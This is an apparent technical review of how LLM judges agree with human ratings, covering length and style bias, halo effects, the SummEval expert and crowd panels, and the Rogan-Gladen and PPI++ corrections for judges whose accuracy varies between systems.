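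Padding answers with text that adds nothing is a direct way to test for a length effect. In the 2023 study of MT-Bench, two of three judges each favored the repetitively padded version of 91.3% of 23 answers, while GPT-4 did so for 8.7%. Yang and colleagues added a fixed, harmless passage and found a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B but only about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. These tests may not predict how a judge scores naturally long answers, whose extra text is sometimes useful.

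LLM judges have different preferences, and an overall correlation with human ratings can hide those differences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four judges but none in Skywork. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that fake references and rich formatting influence both human and LLM judges. Comparing a judge's scores with human ratings can't reveal a bias that both share.

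Style may also reveal which model is stronger. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) examined pairs of answers to maths problems where only one was correct, and found that judges tended to favour answers from the model that was better overall. The researchers suspect that better models write more convincingly. A judge that relied on such cues would often be right, because better models usually are, but it would err when the weaker model had the correct answer. It would also exaggerate the gap between the two models, as some judges did in the study by Gera and colleagues. Gera and colleagues suggest that style may explain some of the biases they found, including those towards particular systems, but they didn't test this.

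### Telling the causes apart

Most of these experiments measured average scores or win rates, so the effects this table lists for agreement within a system are predictions from the mechanisms.

| Cause | Agreement within a system | Average score | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preference or family preference | Little change | Too high for related systems | Have unrelated judges score the same outputs |
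| Shared errors | Lower for similar systems | Too high for similar systems | Give the judge the correct answers |
| Errors that are hard to catch | Lower for systems that make them | Too high for those systems | Compare how often the judge catches each type of error |
| Constant leniency | Lower for weak systems, if the judge approves all good outputs | Too high, especially for weak systems | Compare the share of bad outputs approved for each system |
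| Length or style | Slightly lower | Too high for systems with the favoured style | Pad or rewrite the outputs and score them again |

If a judge favours a system by adding the same amount to all of its scores, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings within that system doesn't change, unless the increase pushes many scores to the top of the scale. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures favouritism by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the average rank other judges give it. Comparisons between judges miss biases that the judges share, such as their apparent preference for Athene-70B, so these comparisons can't replace human ratings of the same outputs.

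For a yes/no judge, an evaluator can start by calculating sensitivity and specificity (the shares of good and bad outputs that the judge labels correctly) for each system. If neither differs between systems, constant leniency or strictness is enough to explain the shifted averages. If only specificity is lower for one system, the judge is missing that system's particular errors. If sensitivity is also higher, the judge may be favouring the system, or the judge and the system may have similar knowledge.

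An evaluator can separate those last two explanations by having the judge answer the questions and looking only at the ones it gets right. The judge and a candidate can't share a wrong answer on those questions, so if the judge still approves more of one candidate's wrong answers, favouritism, style or the type of error is a more likely cause. The test doesn't work for the judge's own answers, because they are all correct on those questions. It also needs plenty of wrong answers from each system. With only ten, an observed specificity of 70% has a margin of error of nearly 30 points.

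## Why agreement differs between quality dimensions

A judge that rates the same summaries on several dimensions usually agrees with people better on some than on others. In 2023, GPT-4's pooled Spearman correlation with the SummEval experts was highest for consistency (0.556) and lowest for coherence (0.427). With the same prompt, ChatGPT's correlation was highest for relevance and lowest for fluency. When Shen and colleagues had ChatGPT pick from fixed descriptions instead of writing a reason, its correlation was highest for coherence (0.424). So which dimensions show the most agreement depends on the judge and the prompt as well as on how hard each dimension is to assess.

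### Newer judges

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested a late-2023 version of GPT-4, and Narayanan tested six sizes of Qwen2.5. The table gives Pearson correlations with the experts' ratings. The March 2023 row covers only the 12 abstractive systems and the Qwen rows cover all 16, so small differences between them mean little.

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
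|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.600 | 0.428 | 0.527 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (late 2023) | 0.572 | 0.752 | 0.617 | 0.588 | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.099 | 0.057 | 0.087 | 0.288 | 0.133 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.378 | 0.425 | 0.355 | 0.461 | 0.405 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.229 | 0.433 | 0.206 | 0.418 | 0.321 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.373 | 0.637 | 0.393 | 0.531 | 0.484 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.476 | 0.641 | 0.265 | 0.572 | 0.489 |
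| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 | 0.550 |

Agreement with human ratings on fluency was the second highest of any dimension for both versions of GPT-4, but the lowest for the largest Qwen model. Agreement also didn't improve evenly with model size. Between 7B and 32B, it rose from 0.373 to 0.568 on coherence, fell slightly on consistency, and fell to 0.265 on fluency before recovering. Narayanan attributes such drops to sensitivity to the prompt, but couldn't test this because the study used only one prompt template.

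### Allowing for noise in the ratings

Human ratings are noisier on some dimensions than on others, and this noise limits how closely even a perfect judge's scores could correlate with them. Dividing a judge's correlation by the reliability ceiling (the square root of the ratings' reliability) shows how much of the achievable correlation the judge reached. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Dimension | Reliability of the experts' average | Ceiling | Judge's correlation | Correlation divided by ceiling |
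|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.594 | 0.70 |
| Coherence | 0.792 | 0.890 | 0.568 | 0.64 |
| Consistency | 0.964 | 0.982 | 0.605 | 0.62 |
| Fluency | 0.889 | 0.943 | 0.433 | 0.46 |

Consistency drops from first place to third, and relevance moves to first. The raw correlations therefore don't show which dimension the judge handles best. The raw difference between consistency and relevance was also only 0.011, smaller than the standard error of each correlation, which is about 0.016 with 1,600 summaries.

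The correction doesn't always change the leader. For the 7B model, consistency stays just ahead of relevance, at 0.65 to 0.63.

The ceilings may be too high, because the experts' final ratings weren't independent. If the true reliability of the consistency ratings were 0.74 instead of 0.964, consistency would tie with relevance. Fluency is more likely to rank last, because the reliability of its ratings would have to be about 0.49 for it to tie even with consistency.

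### The same summaries, rated by two panels

A high ceiling means that raters agree with each other, but they may be rating something different from what the judge rates. SummEval has ratings from five crowdworkers as well as the three experts, and Narayanan compared the same judge scores with both panels' ratings. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B and two comparisons between human raters.

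| Dimension | Judge and experts | One crowdworker and the other four | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.594 | 0.613 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Coherence | 0.568 | 0.627 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| Fluency | 0.433 | 0.618 | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| Consistency | 0.605 | 0.628 | 0.025 | 0.006 |

The judge's scores correlate with the experts' ratings at 0.433 to 0.605 and with the crowdworkers' at 0.025 to 0.073. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero on every dimension. A larger judge doesn't help, since average agreement with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.019 and 0.053 for all six models.

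Correcting for noise in the crowd's ratings also makes little difference. Their averages have a reliability of 0.82 to 0.83, and dividing the judge's best result by the ceiling this implies raises it only from 0.07 to 0.08. By the usual standards, both panels provide sound reference scores.

Differences between articles account for 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' average scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Differences between systems account for only about 1%, which is no more than chance, while for the experts they account for 18% to 34%. The crowdworkers were therefore responding to something common to all 16 summaries of an article, so their ratings are no use for ranking summarizers.

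Narayanan tested several explanations for the gap:

- **Noisy crowd ratings.** The crowdworkers predict each other well. On relevance they do so slightly better than the experts, at 0.613 compared with 0.595.
- **A general impression.** The crowdworkers might have rated overall quality whatever the dimension. Their average over all four dimensions should then follow the experts' average, but the correlation between the two is only 0.068.
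- **Length.** The crowd's ratings hardly correlate with summary length (0.087 at most). The judge's scores do, but controlling for length lowers the share of their variance that lies between systems only from 0.395 to 0.369.
- **A weak judge.** The experts predict the crowd's ratings about as badly as the judge does.
- **The scoring method.** Using the judge's most probable digit instead of a weighted average gives the same pattern.

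These results do not identify the cause. The two panels had the same instructions, but only the experts had a second round, so the panels differed in procedure as well as people. The judge's prompt used criteria from earlier work on LLM judges instead of the instructions the raters saw. The study also covers only one dataset and one model family. Of the 13 resources Narayanan checked, only SummEval allowed this comparison for individual outputs.

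The published figures don't rule out the possibility that someone attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong systems' summaries of the same articles. If that happened, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other, and their scores would still vary between articles but not between systems. Narayanan checked the number of ratings and the agreement within each panel, but neither check would detect this error. SummEval also reports almost no correlation between the panels, so the error would have to be in the original data.

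A claim that a judge agrees with people on coherence is incomplete without saying which people. The evidence also doesn't show that judges generally agree more with experts. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets and found that, for graded ratings, every model correlated better with non-experts. But its expert and non-expert ratings mostly come from different datasets with different tasks, whereas Narayanan's two panels rated the same summaries. A developer should collect ratings from people whose standards the product has to meet, and name that group when reporting the correlation.

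### Marking down the wrong quality

A judge may also apply the wrong criterion. Shen and colleagues found examples in the reasons ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave for their scores. ChatGPT called one summary "well-written and grammatically correct" but gave it 3 out of 5 for fluency because it left out details from the article. ChatGPT gave another summary a 1 for consistency, partly for repeating a phrase. GPT-4 gave a one-sentence summary a 1 for fluency because it contained too little information.

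In a preliminary check, ChatGPT gave reasons unrelated to consistency for 42% of its consistency ratings of Improve-abs, the weakest system, compared with 10% for T5, one of the strongest. Confusion between criteria can therefore also make a judge's agreement with human ratings vary across systems.

However, the reason a judge gives may not be what produced its score. The multiple-choice prompt ruled out irrelevant reasons and raised ChatGPT's average fluency score from 2.59 to 3.66, closer to the experts' 4.61. But ChatGPT's Spearman correlation with human ratings improved for coherence and fluency, while it fell for consistency and relevance.

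Hu and colleagues tested for confusion directly by damaging one quality of a text and checking which scores fell. They took 1,000 good texts, including summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables, and damaged each in 18 ways. The judges rated every version on 11 criteria, one at a time, from 1 to 5. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average score fell for four kinds of damage and five of the criteria.

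| Damage | Intended target | Fluency | Coherence | Grammar | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammar | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | Non-contradiction | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A missing sentence | Informativeness | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

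Spelling mistakes should lower fluency, since the definition of fluency includes correct grammar. But a false statement can be grammatical, and it still lowered a text's grammar score by 2.78 points. It also lowered the coherence score by 2.91 points, while putting the sentences in the wrong order lowered it by only 0.15.

Adding details that the source didn't support had a narrower effect. It lowered the score for avoiding hallucination by 2.17 points and the score for fluency by only 0.27.

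Human annotators compared the damaged and original texts to check which criteria each kind of damage should affect. With detailed definitions, their verdicts matched the researchers' expectations for 94.4% of the combinations of damage type and criterion, but they saw only four of the 1,000 texts. GPT-4 wrote most of the damaged versions. A changed fact can make a text contradict itself, so some of the lost coherence points may be justified, but this can't explain the lost grammar points.

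GPT-4 detected the intended damage more reliably than GPT-3.5, but it also lowered more scores that should have stayed the same. On SummEval, its scores on different dimensions seemed even more entangled than GPT-3.5's, although it agreed better with the experts on three of the four dimensions. A judge that agrees better with people may therefore still fail to keep the dimensions apart.

To reduce the models' confusion between criteria, Hu and colleagues told them to consider only the given criterion, had them list relevant problems before scoring, had them check their own evaluations, and gave them the definitions of the other criteria. None of these had a consistently large effect. The models reacted in much the same way when the prompt named no criterion, which suggests that they rely on a general idea of good writing. These models are now obsolete, but the test would work equally well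 on a current judge.

### Halo effects

Psychologists speak of a halo effect when a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities. An ordinary validation can easily miss it. Suppose a judge ignores the dimension it is asked about and always reports overall quality, meaning the average of the experts' four scores. If the four dimensions have equal variance and each pair of them correlates at $\bar{r}$, the judge's correlation with every dimension is

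$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 3\bar{r}}{4}}$$

Narayanan puts the experts' average correlation between dimensions at 0.438. At that level, a judge that scored only overall quality could reach a correlation of 0.76 with each dimension. It could thus beat every judge in the first table on all four dimensions without distinguishing fluency from factual accuracy. Even if its scores correlated at only 0.7 with overall quality, it would reach 0.53 on each dimension, close to Qwen2.5-32B's average of 0.55.

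Correlating the judge's scores for each dimension with the human scores for every dimension can show whether the judge separates the dimensions. If it does, its fluency scores, for example, should correlate better with human fluency scores than with human scores for any other dimension. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 didn't always pass this test on SummEval. Its scores for one dimension sometimes correlated better with the experts' scores for another than with their scores for the same one, and its scores for different dimensions were mostly more similar to each other than the experts' were.

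*UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) provides data for a similar comparison, with human annotations of 2,025 summaries from nine types of text. Completeness is the share of a text's key facts that the summary includes, and conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact. When a GPT-4 Turbo judge was asked about completeness, its scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with the human completeness scores, and asking about coherence instead still gave a correlation of 0.48 with those same human scores. For the human conciseness scores, asking about relevance instead of conciseness made no real difference (0.29 compared with 0.30). The comparison is rough because the prompts also differed in other ways.

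Some correlation between dimensions is genuine, because a careless writer may be both unclear and inaccurate. Sunkavalli tried to separate this from halo by fitting a Rasch model to essay scores and correlating the unexplained parts of the scores across traits. This residual correlation averaged 0.264 across the 12 LLM judges (range 0.15 to 0.49), while trained human raters, scoring other essays, had values between 0.00 and 0.26. But when Sunkavalli put human and LLM ratings of the same essays into one model, the same human raters' values rose to between 0.36 and 0.59, higher than the LLMs'. Halo figures from studies with different essays or statistical models therefore can't be compared.

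A common precaution is to ask the judge about one dimension at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) takes this precaution in its main experiments, and a survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), warns that each criterion added to a prompt creates more ways for criteria to interfere with one another. But separate requests aren't enough, since Shen and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both asked about one dimension at a time and still found confusion between dimensions.

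### Cases that only judges find hard

In their October 2026 study, Cong and colleagues also compared hard cases by dimension, where a case is one summary rated on one dimension. As in their comparison of system types, a case is hard for a group if the gap between the actual ratings and those their Rasch model predicts is above the group's median. The gap is

$$H_{id} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} \left| y_{rid} - \hat{y}_{rid} \right|$$

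Here $y_{rid}$ is rater $r$'s score for summary $i$ on dimension $d$, $\hat{y}_{rid}$ is the predicted score and $R$ is the number of raters.

| Dimension | Hard for people (%) | Hard for judges (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8 | 74.7 | +23.9 |
| Fluency | 48.9 | 48.9 | -0.1 |
| Relevance | 43.0 | 41.6 | -1.4 |
| Coherence | 57.3 | 34.8 | -22.5 |

Different cases were mostly difficult for people and for judges. Over all 6,400 cases, the Spearman correlation between the two groups' values of $H$ was only 0.089, compared with 0.371 for their estimates of the summaries' quality. The contrast for consistency remained without the crowdworkers and the judges under 7 billion parameters, with a difference of 26.2 points.

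Cong and colleagues suggest that consistency is hard for judges because they have to check each claim against the article, while coherence depends on an overall impression, and people's standards for that vary. In line with this, the number of digits and negations in a summary helped a classifier predict which consistency cases were easy for people but hard for judges. Such predictions could help decide which cases to send to a human, but they were only modestly accurate. Given one of these cases and one other case, the classifier would identify the right one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

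The results don't necessarily mean that judges make more mistakes on consistency, though. The Rasch model gives each summary a single quality level and assumes that its scores on all dimensions follow from it. The experts gave the SummEval summary in which an incident is "caught on a manhole cover" 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. A model with one quality level per summary would predict intermediate scores for both, so even a perfect judge's ratings would be far from the prediction. Some of the 74.7% may therefore come from judges that correctly rate consistency separately from the other dimensions. The researchers caution that a high $H$ can reflect disagreement between raters or features of the data that the model leaves out. This also helps explain how consistency can be the hardest dimension for judges here and still have some of the highest correlations with the experts.

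### Averages and new dimensions

An average over dimensions can hide differences between judges on individual dimensions. The 7B and 14B Qwen models have almost the same mean correlation, 0.484 and 0.489. But the 14B model's correlation is 0.10 higher on coherence and 0.13 lower on fluency, so the averages don't show which model is the better judge of either quality.

Pooling different tasks has a similar effect. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-v3.2, rate 150 items from six benchmarks. They compared the two groups' average scores using the intraclass correlation, which falls when the scores differ in level or in order. On a scale of 0 to 5, it was 0.853 for all the items together but only 0.582 for SummEval and 0.517 for the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench. The six benchmarks'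 separate values average 0.72. The pooled figure is higher because it also reflects agreement on which benchmarks' items score higher on average.

The low intraclass correlation for SummEval probably reflects a narrow range of scores more than large errors. The models' average scores differed from people's by 10.0% of the scale on SummEval and 10.2% on STS-B, a sentence-similarity benchmark, yet the intraclass correlation for STS-B was 0.905. A narrow range of scores can also make agreement differ between quality dimensions. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so the exact figures are uncertain.

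For news summaries in *UniSumEval*, a GPT-4 Turbo judge's correlation with human ratings was 0.63 for faithfulness, 0.57 for completeness and 0.11 for conciseness, and the average, 0.44, isn't close to any of them. The same judge's correlation for completeness was 0.32 on booking conversations and 0.68 on science fiction, so even a figure for one dimension may not apply to another kind of text. The faithfulness correlation may also be somewhat inflated, because the annotators saw a language model's verdict and reasoning on each sentence. This raised their agreement with each other from 0.28 to 0.63 and may have moved their labels towards an LLM judge's.

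An LLM judge's good agreement with people on some dimensions is weak evidence that it will agree with them on a new one. Bavaresco and colleagues found no model that was best on every dimension. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on acceptability and verbosity, two Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency, and all the models did badly at judging how engaging a text was. Agreement can differ widely even between related dimensions. GPT-4o's average kappa with human labels was 0.49 on the toxicity dataset ToxicChat but -0.24 on the safety dataset DICES-990. People's agreement with each other on DICES-990 was also low, at 0.27, but that doesn't explain why GPT-4o's kappa was negative.

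Defining a new dimension carefully may not improve agreement much. When Hu and colleagues varied the definitions from a bare term to a detailed description of each score, GPT-3.5's ratings hardly changed, except for unfamiliar terms such as "non-hallucination". If a company gives a familiar word like "relevance" a special meaning, the judge may still apply the ordinary one.

A new dimension therefore needs its own human ratings. Before paying for them, a developer can run a small version of the damage test by taking a few dozen good outputs, degrading only the new quality in each, and checking whether the judge's score for that quality falls while its other scores stay the same. Passing doesn't prove that the judge agrees with people, but a judge that gives the degraded and original outputs the same score for that quality isn't ready for human validation.

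## Comparing systems when the judge's accuracy is uneven

Suppose system A answers 80% of questions correctly and system B 75%. A yes/no judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 on A's answers, but a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on B's. It approves $0.80 \times 0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.10 = 66\%$ of A's answers and $0.75 \times 0.90 + 0.25 \times 0.30 = 75\%$ of B's. The judge therefore rates B nine percentage points above A, even though B's true accuracy is five points lower.

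You can't tell from the per-candidate correlations, 0.59 for A and 0.60 for B, that the judge is stricter with A, and judging more answers doesn't help. There are two main ways to correct the comparison with human labels.

### Correcting with the judge's error rates

Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The judge approves a share

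$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and was designed for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta_{RG} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{J}$$

To use the formula, an evaluator has people label a calibration set, then measures the share of correct answers the judge approves and the share of wrong answers it rejects. The evaluator then runs the judge on the new outputs and puts the share it approves into the formula with the other two. With each system's own error rates, the formula gives the true values, $0.56/0.70 = 0.80$ for A and $0.45/0.60 = 0.75$ for B.

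*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction because it can reuse old labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every system, the calibration set can come from a system with a very different accuracy, and a new system needs no human labels of its own.

In the example they aren't the same. Applying B's error rates to both systems gives A a score of $0.36/0.60 = 0.60$, so A now looks 15 points worse than B. Applying A's error rates to both makes the gap 13 points. With shared error rates, the $q_0$ terms cancel and the corrected gap is

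$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{J}$$

Applying the same calibration to two systems divides the gap between their scores by a positive number below one, which widens the gap without changing its sign. This can restore a gap that was shrunk by a judge equally accurate on both systems, but if the judge has ranked the systems in the wrong order, it makes the error larger.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, use the same relation to argue for choosing judges by $J$, the fraction of the true difference between systems that remains in a judge's scores. In one example, 8.3% of outputs break a rule. One judge has an accuracy of 0.90 and a $J$ of 0.49, and another has an accuracy of 0.85 and a $J$ of 0.61. The second judge preserves more of the difference between systems even though it makes more errors overall. The argument assumes that a judge's error rates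 are the same for every system, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### Correcting with the system's own labels

PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining a few reliable labels with many cheap predictions. It needs human labels for a random sample of outputs from the system under test. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{PPI++} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

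where $\bar{Y}$ is the share of the labelled outputs that people call correct, $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of those same outputs that the judge approves, and $\hat p$ is the share it approves among the unlabelled outputs.

Suppose people label 100 of A's answers and find 77 correct. The judge approves 64 of the 100, and 66% of several thousand others. This suggests that the labelled answers were slightly worse than A's usual ones, so the estimate should be a little above 77%. The weight $\lambda$ multiplies the difference of 0.02 between the judge's two approval rates, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the estimate is $0.77 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.78$.

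When there are many unlabelled outputs, the weight that gives the narrowest interval is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)J}{p(1-p)}$$

For A, $\lambda^*$ is $0.112/0.224 = 0.50$. In practice, software estimates it from the labelled outputs. If the judge is no better than chance on this system, $\lambda^*$ is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. If the judge is stricter with A than with B, both $\hat p$ and $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ are lower for A, so the strictness cancels out.

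*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimate has the same form as the PPI++ estimate, with $\lambda = 1/J$. For system A, $\lambda$ is 1.43 and the estimate is 0.80. The two methods treat the two-point gap between 64% and 66% differently. PPI++ assumes that both groups of answers come from A, so the gap is mostly chance and should get a small weight. Rogan-Gladen allows the labelled answers to come from another system. In that case, a two-point gap in approval reflects a larger gap in accuracy, because the judge's errors shrink the difference.

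The larger weight also magnifies noise. The table shows 95% margins of error for A's accuracy when humans label 200 of A's answers and the judge scores an unlimited number.

| Method | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 |
| PPI++ | ±4.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±7.6 |

Someone who has 200 labels for A and applies Rogan-Gladen would do better to ignore the judge.

### Why a mismatch is magnified

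Suppose an evaluator corrects A's score with error rates measured on B. Fiedler derives the resulting error for large calibration sets. With $\Delta$ meaning A's value minus B's,

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta_A\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta_A)\,\Delta q_0}{J_B}$$

In the example, the numerator is $0.8 \times (-0.10) - 0.2 \times 0.20 = -0.12$. Dividing it by 0.60, the judge's $J$ on B, gives an error of -0.20, so A receives 0.60 instead of its true 0.80. If the judge's $J$ on B were 0.2, the same mismatch would give an error of -0.60. In Fiedler's simulations of a judge with a $J$ of 0.3 on one system and 0.6 on the other, sharing calibration gave worse results than no correction.

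The two terms can partly cancel if the judge has lower sensitivity and lower specificity on A, because $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are then both negative and the errors have opposite signs. If the judge is stricter with A, its sensitivity is lower and its specificity is higher, so the errors have the same sign and add together.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each system and the difference $\Delta J$ with an interval, and treating an interval that excludes zero as a sign that shared calibration isn't defensible. Fiedler acknowledges that an interval that includes zero is much weaker evidence in favour of shared calibration. A judge that is stricter with one system can have nearly the same $J$ on both, because its higher specificity offsets its lower sensitivity. With 200 labelled answers from each system in the example, $\Delta J$ would be about 0.10 ± 0.18, which includes zero, but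 the differences in sensitivity (-0.10 ± 0.08) and specificity (0.20 ± 0.16) would both exclude it. Comparing the two rates separately is therefore safer.

### Two subjects from MMLU-Pro

Fiedler tested the corrections on answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key supplies the true labels. The judge, Mistral Large, received each question and the model's reasoning with the final answer removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A third of the questions served as the calibration set. For shared calibration, Fiedler used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were the current system and Gemma a new one. PPI++ used the same number of labels, split between the two models.

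The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals.

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| $J$ on Gemma 3 | 0.094 | 0.397 |
| $J$ on Qwen 2.5 | 0.382 | 0.516 |
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.003 |
| Raw judge scores | -0.127 (-0.173 to -0.079) | -0.046 (-0.078 to -0.016) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | -0.330 (-0.493 to -0.194) | -0.089 (-0.156 to -0.030) |
| Rogan-Gladen, own labels | -0.002 (-0.635 to +0.528) | -0.037 (-0.176 to +0.081) |
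| PPI++ | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | -0.009 (-0.084 to +0.059) |

In biology, the raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and shared calibration more than doubled the error. Mistral Large, the judge, approved 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but 74.6% of Gemma's. By Fiedler's formula, this mismatch should make Gemma's corrected accuracy about 0.46 too low. It was 0.52 too low, at 0.244 instead of 0.766. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to each model separately, using its own labels, avoided a confidently wrong result, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

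PPI++ picked the right model, but its interval also missed the true difference. Fiedler takes this as a sign that no estimator is safe when $J$ is so low. The miss could also be due to chance, because with a weak judge PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions, and Gemma may have done unusually well on the ones in this calibration set. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave a similar estimate of +0.137, but it used the same split of questions, so it isn't independent evidence.

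Some of the judge's apparent errors may also have been sound judgments. The prompt asked about the reasoning, but the answer key covers only the final choice, so the judge is marked wrong if it rejects a lucky answer for its poor reasoning. The second judge had the same sensitivity on Gemma's answers, 0.746, which suggests that something about those answers caused the problem.

Mathematics was the milder case. The two models were nearly tied, and the interval for $\Delta J$ (-0.253 to 0.016) included zero. Raw scores and shared calibration still showed a significant lead for Qwen, while PPI++ correctly found no clear difference. The difference in sensitivity was -0.060, and its interval (-0.099 to -0.021) excluded zero, so comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the judge's uneven accuracy when $\Delta J$ did not. The same was true of engineering questions, where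 the judge's specificity was 0.159 lower on Gemma and shared calibration put Gemma 0.208 ahead when its true lead was 0.012.

Raw scores sometimes gave roughly the right difference between systems by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large had a $J$ of only 0.142 on Gemma and 0.184 on Qwen, but it overrated both by similar amounts, so the raw difference (+0.025) was close to the true one (+0.026). Without labels, nobody could have distinguished this case from the biology one.

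### When each correction works

Lee and colleagues favour Rogan-Gladen, while *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) favours PPI++. Their results don't conflict, because the two papers make different assumptions about where the labels come from.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with fixed error rates and a test set in which half the answers were correct. They varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate was unbiased at every share, but the standard prediction-powered estimate was biased whenever the calibration set's share differed from the test set's. This matters when an evaluator reuses a fixed set of old labels as new outputs arrive, because the share of correct answers may change.

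Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the ones being evaluated. Under this assumption, they prove that for yes/no labels, PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ has the smallest variance any standard estimator can reach with large samples, and that Rogan-Gladen has a larger variance than even the untuned method ($\lambda = 1$).

Another test of the methods used user votes from Chatbot Arena to compare Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a random 10% of the votes, between 41 and 49 per comparison, served as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen. In three of the six combinations of judge and comparison, the raw judge scores were so biased that their intervals never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits.

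But the votes alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, by the usual formula for a proportion, so PPI++ had no visible advantage over ignoring the judge. The judges' estimated $J$ was between 0.14 and 0.46, too low for their ratings to add much. Chen and colleagues note that these values varied by pair of models, though with fewer than 50 votes per pair, much of that variation could be noise.

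Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction is better than using the same labels to estimate accuracy directly from human ratings. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 0.85. When both are 0.90, the correction is better only for systems with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena qualified, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini did qualify on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

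| | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| Whose outputs people label | Any system's | The tested system's |
| What must hold | Same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled and tested outputs | The labelled outputs are a random sample |
| Cost of adding a system | None, if the condition holds | A new set of labels |
| Effect of a low $J$ | Very wide intervals | Little gain over human labels alone |

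PPI++ is therefore the safer choice when a judge's accuracy varies by system. It can't use labels from other systems to reduce the number each system needs, since Fiedler proves that a version of PPI++ adapted to do so becomes the Rogan-Gladen estimator. But much of Rogan-Gladen's potential saving in labels is hard to achieve, because checking whether error rates are equal across systems requires labels from every system.

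With very few labels, even the judge's error rates are uncertain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the system's accuracy and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that is plausible given the labelled outputs. This adds some bias but reduces noise. The method's mean squared error was up to roughly 9% lower than that of other methods, and up to roughly 30% lower when it also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence.

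For scores with more than two levels, Rogan-Gladen needs the probability of each judge score given each human score. On a five-point scale, that means 25 probabilities, many of them estimated from very few outputs. PPI++ doesn't require these probabilities because it uses the average human and judge scores in place of the shares, so it is easier to apply to ratings like SummEval's.

### Comparing two systems on the same inputs

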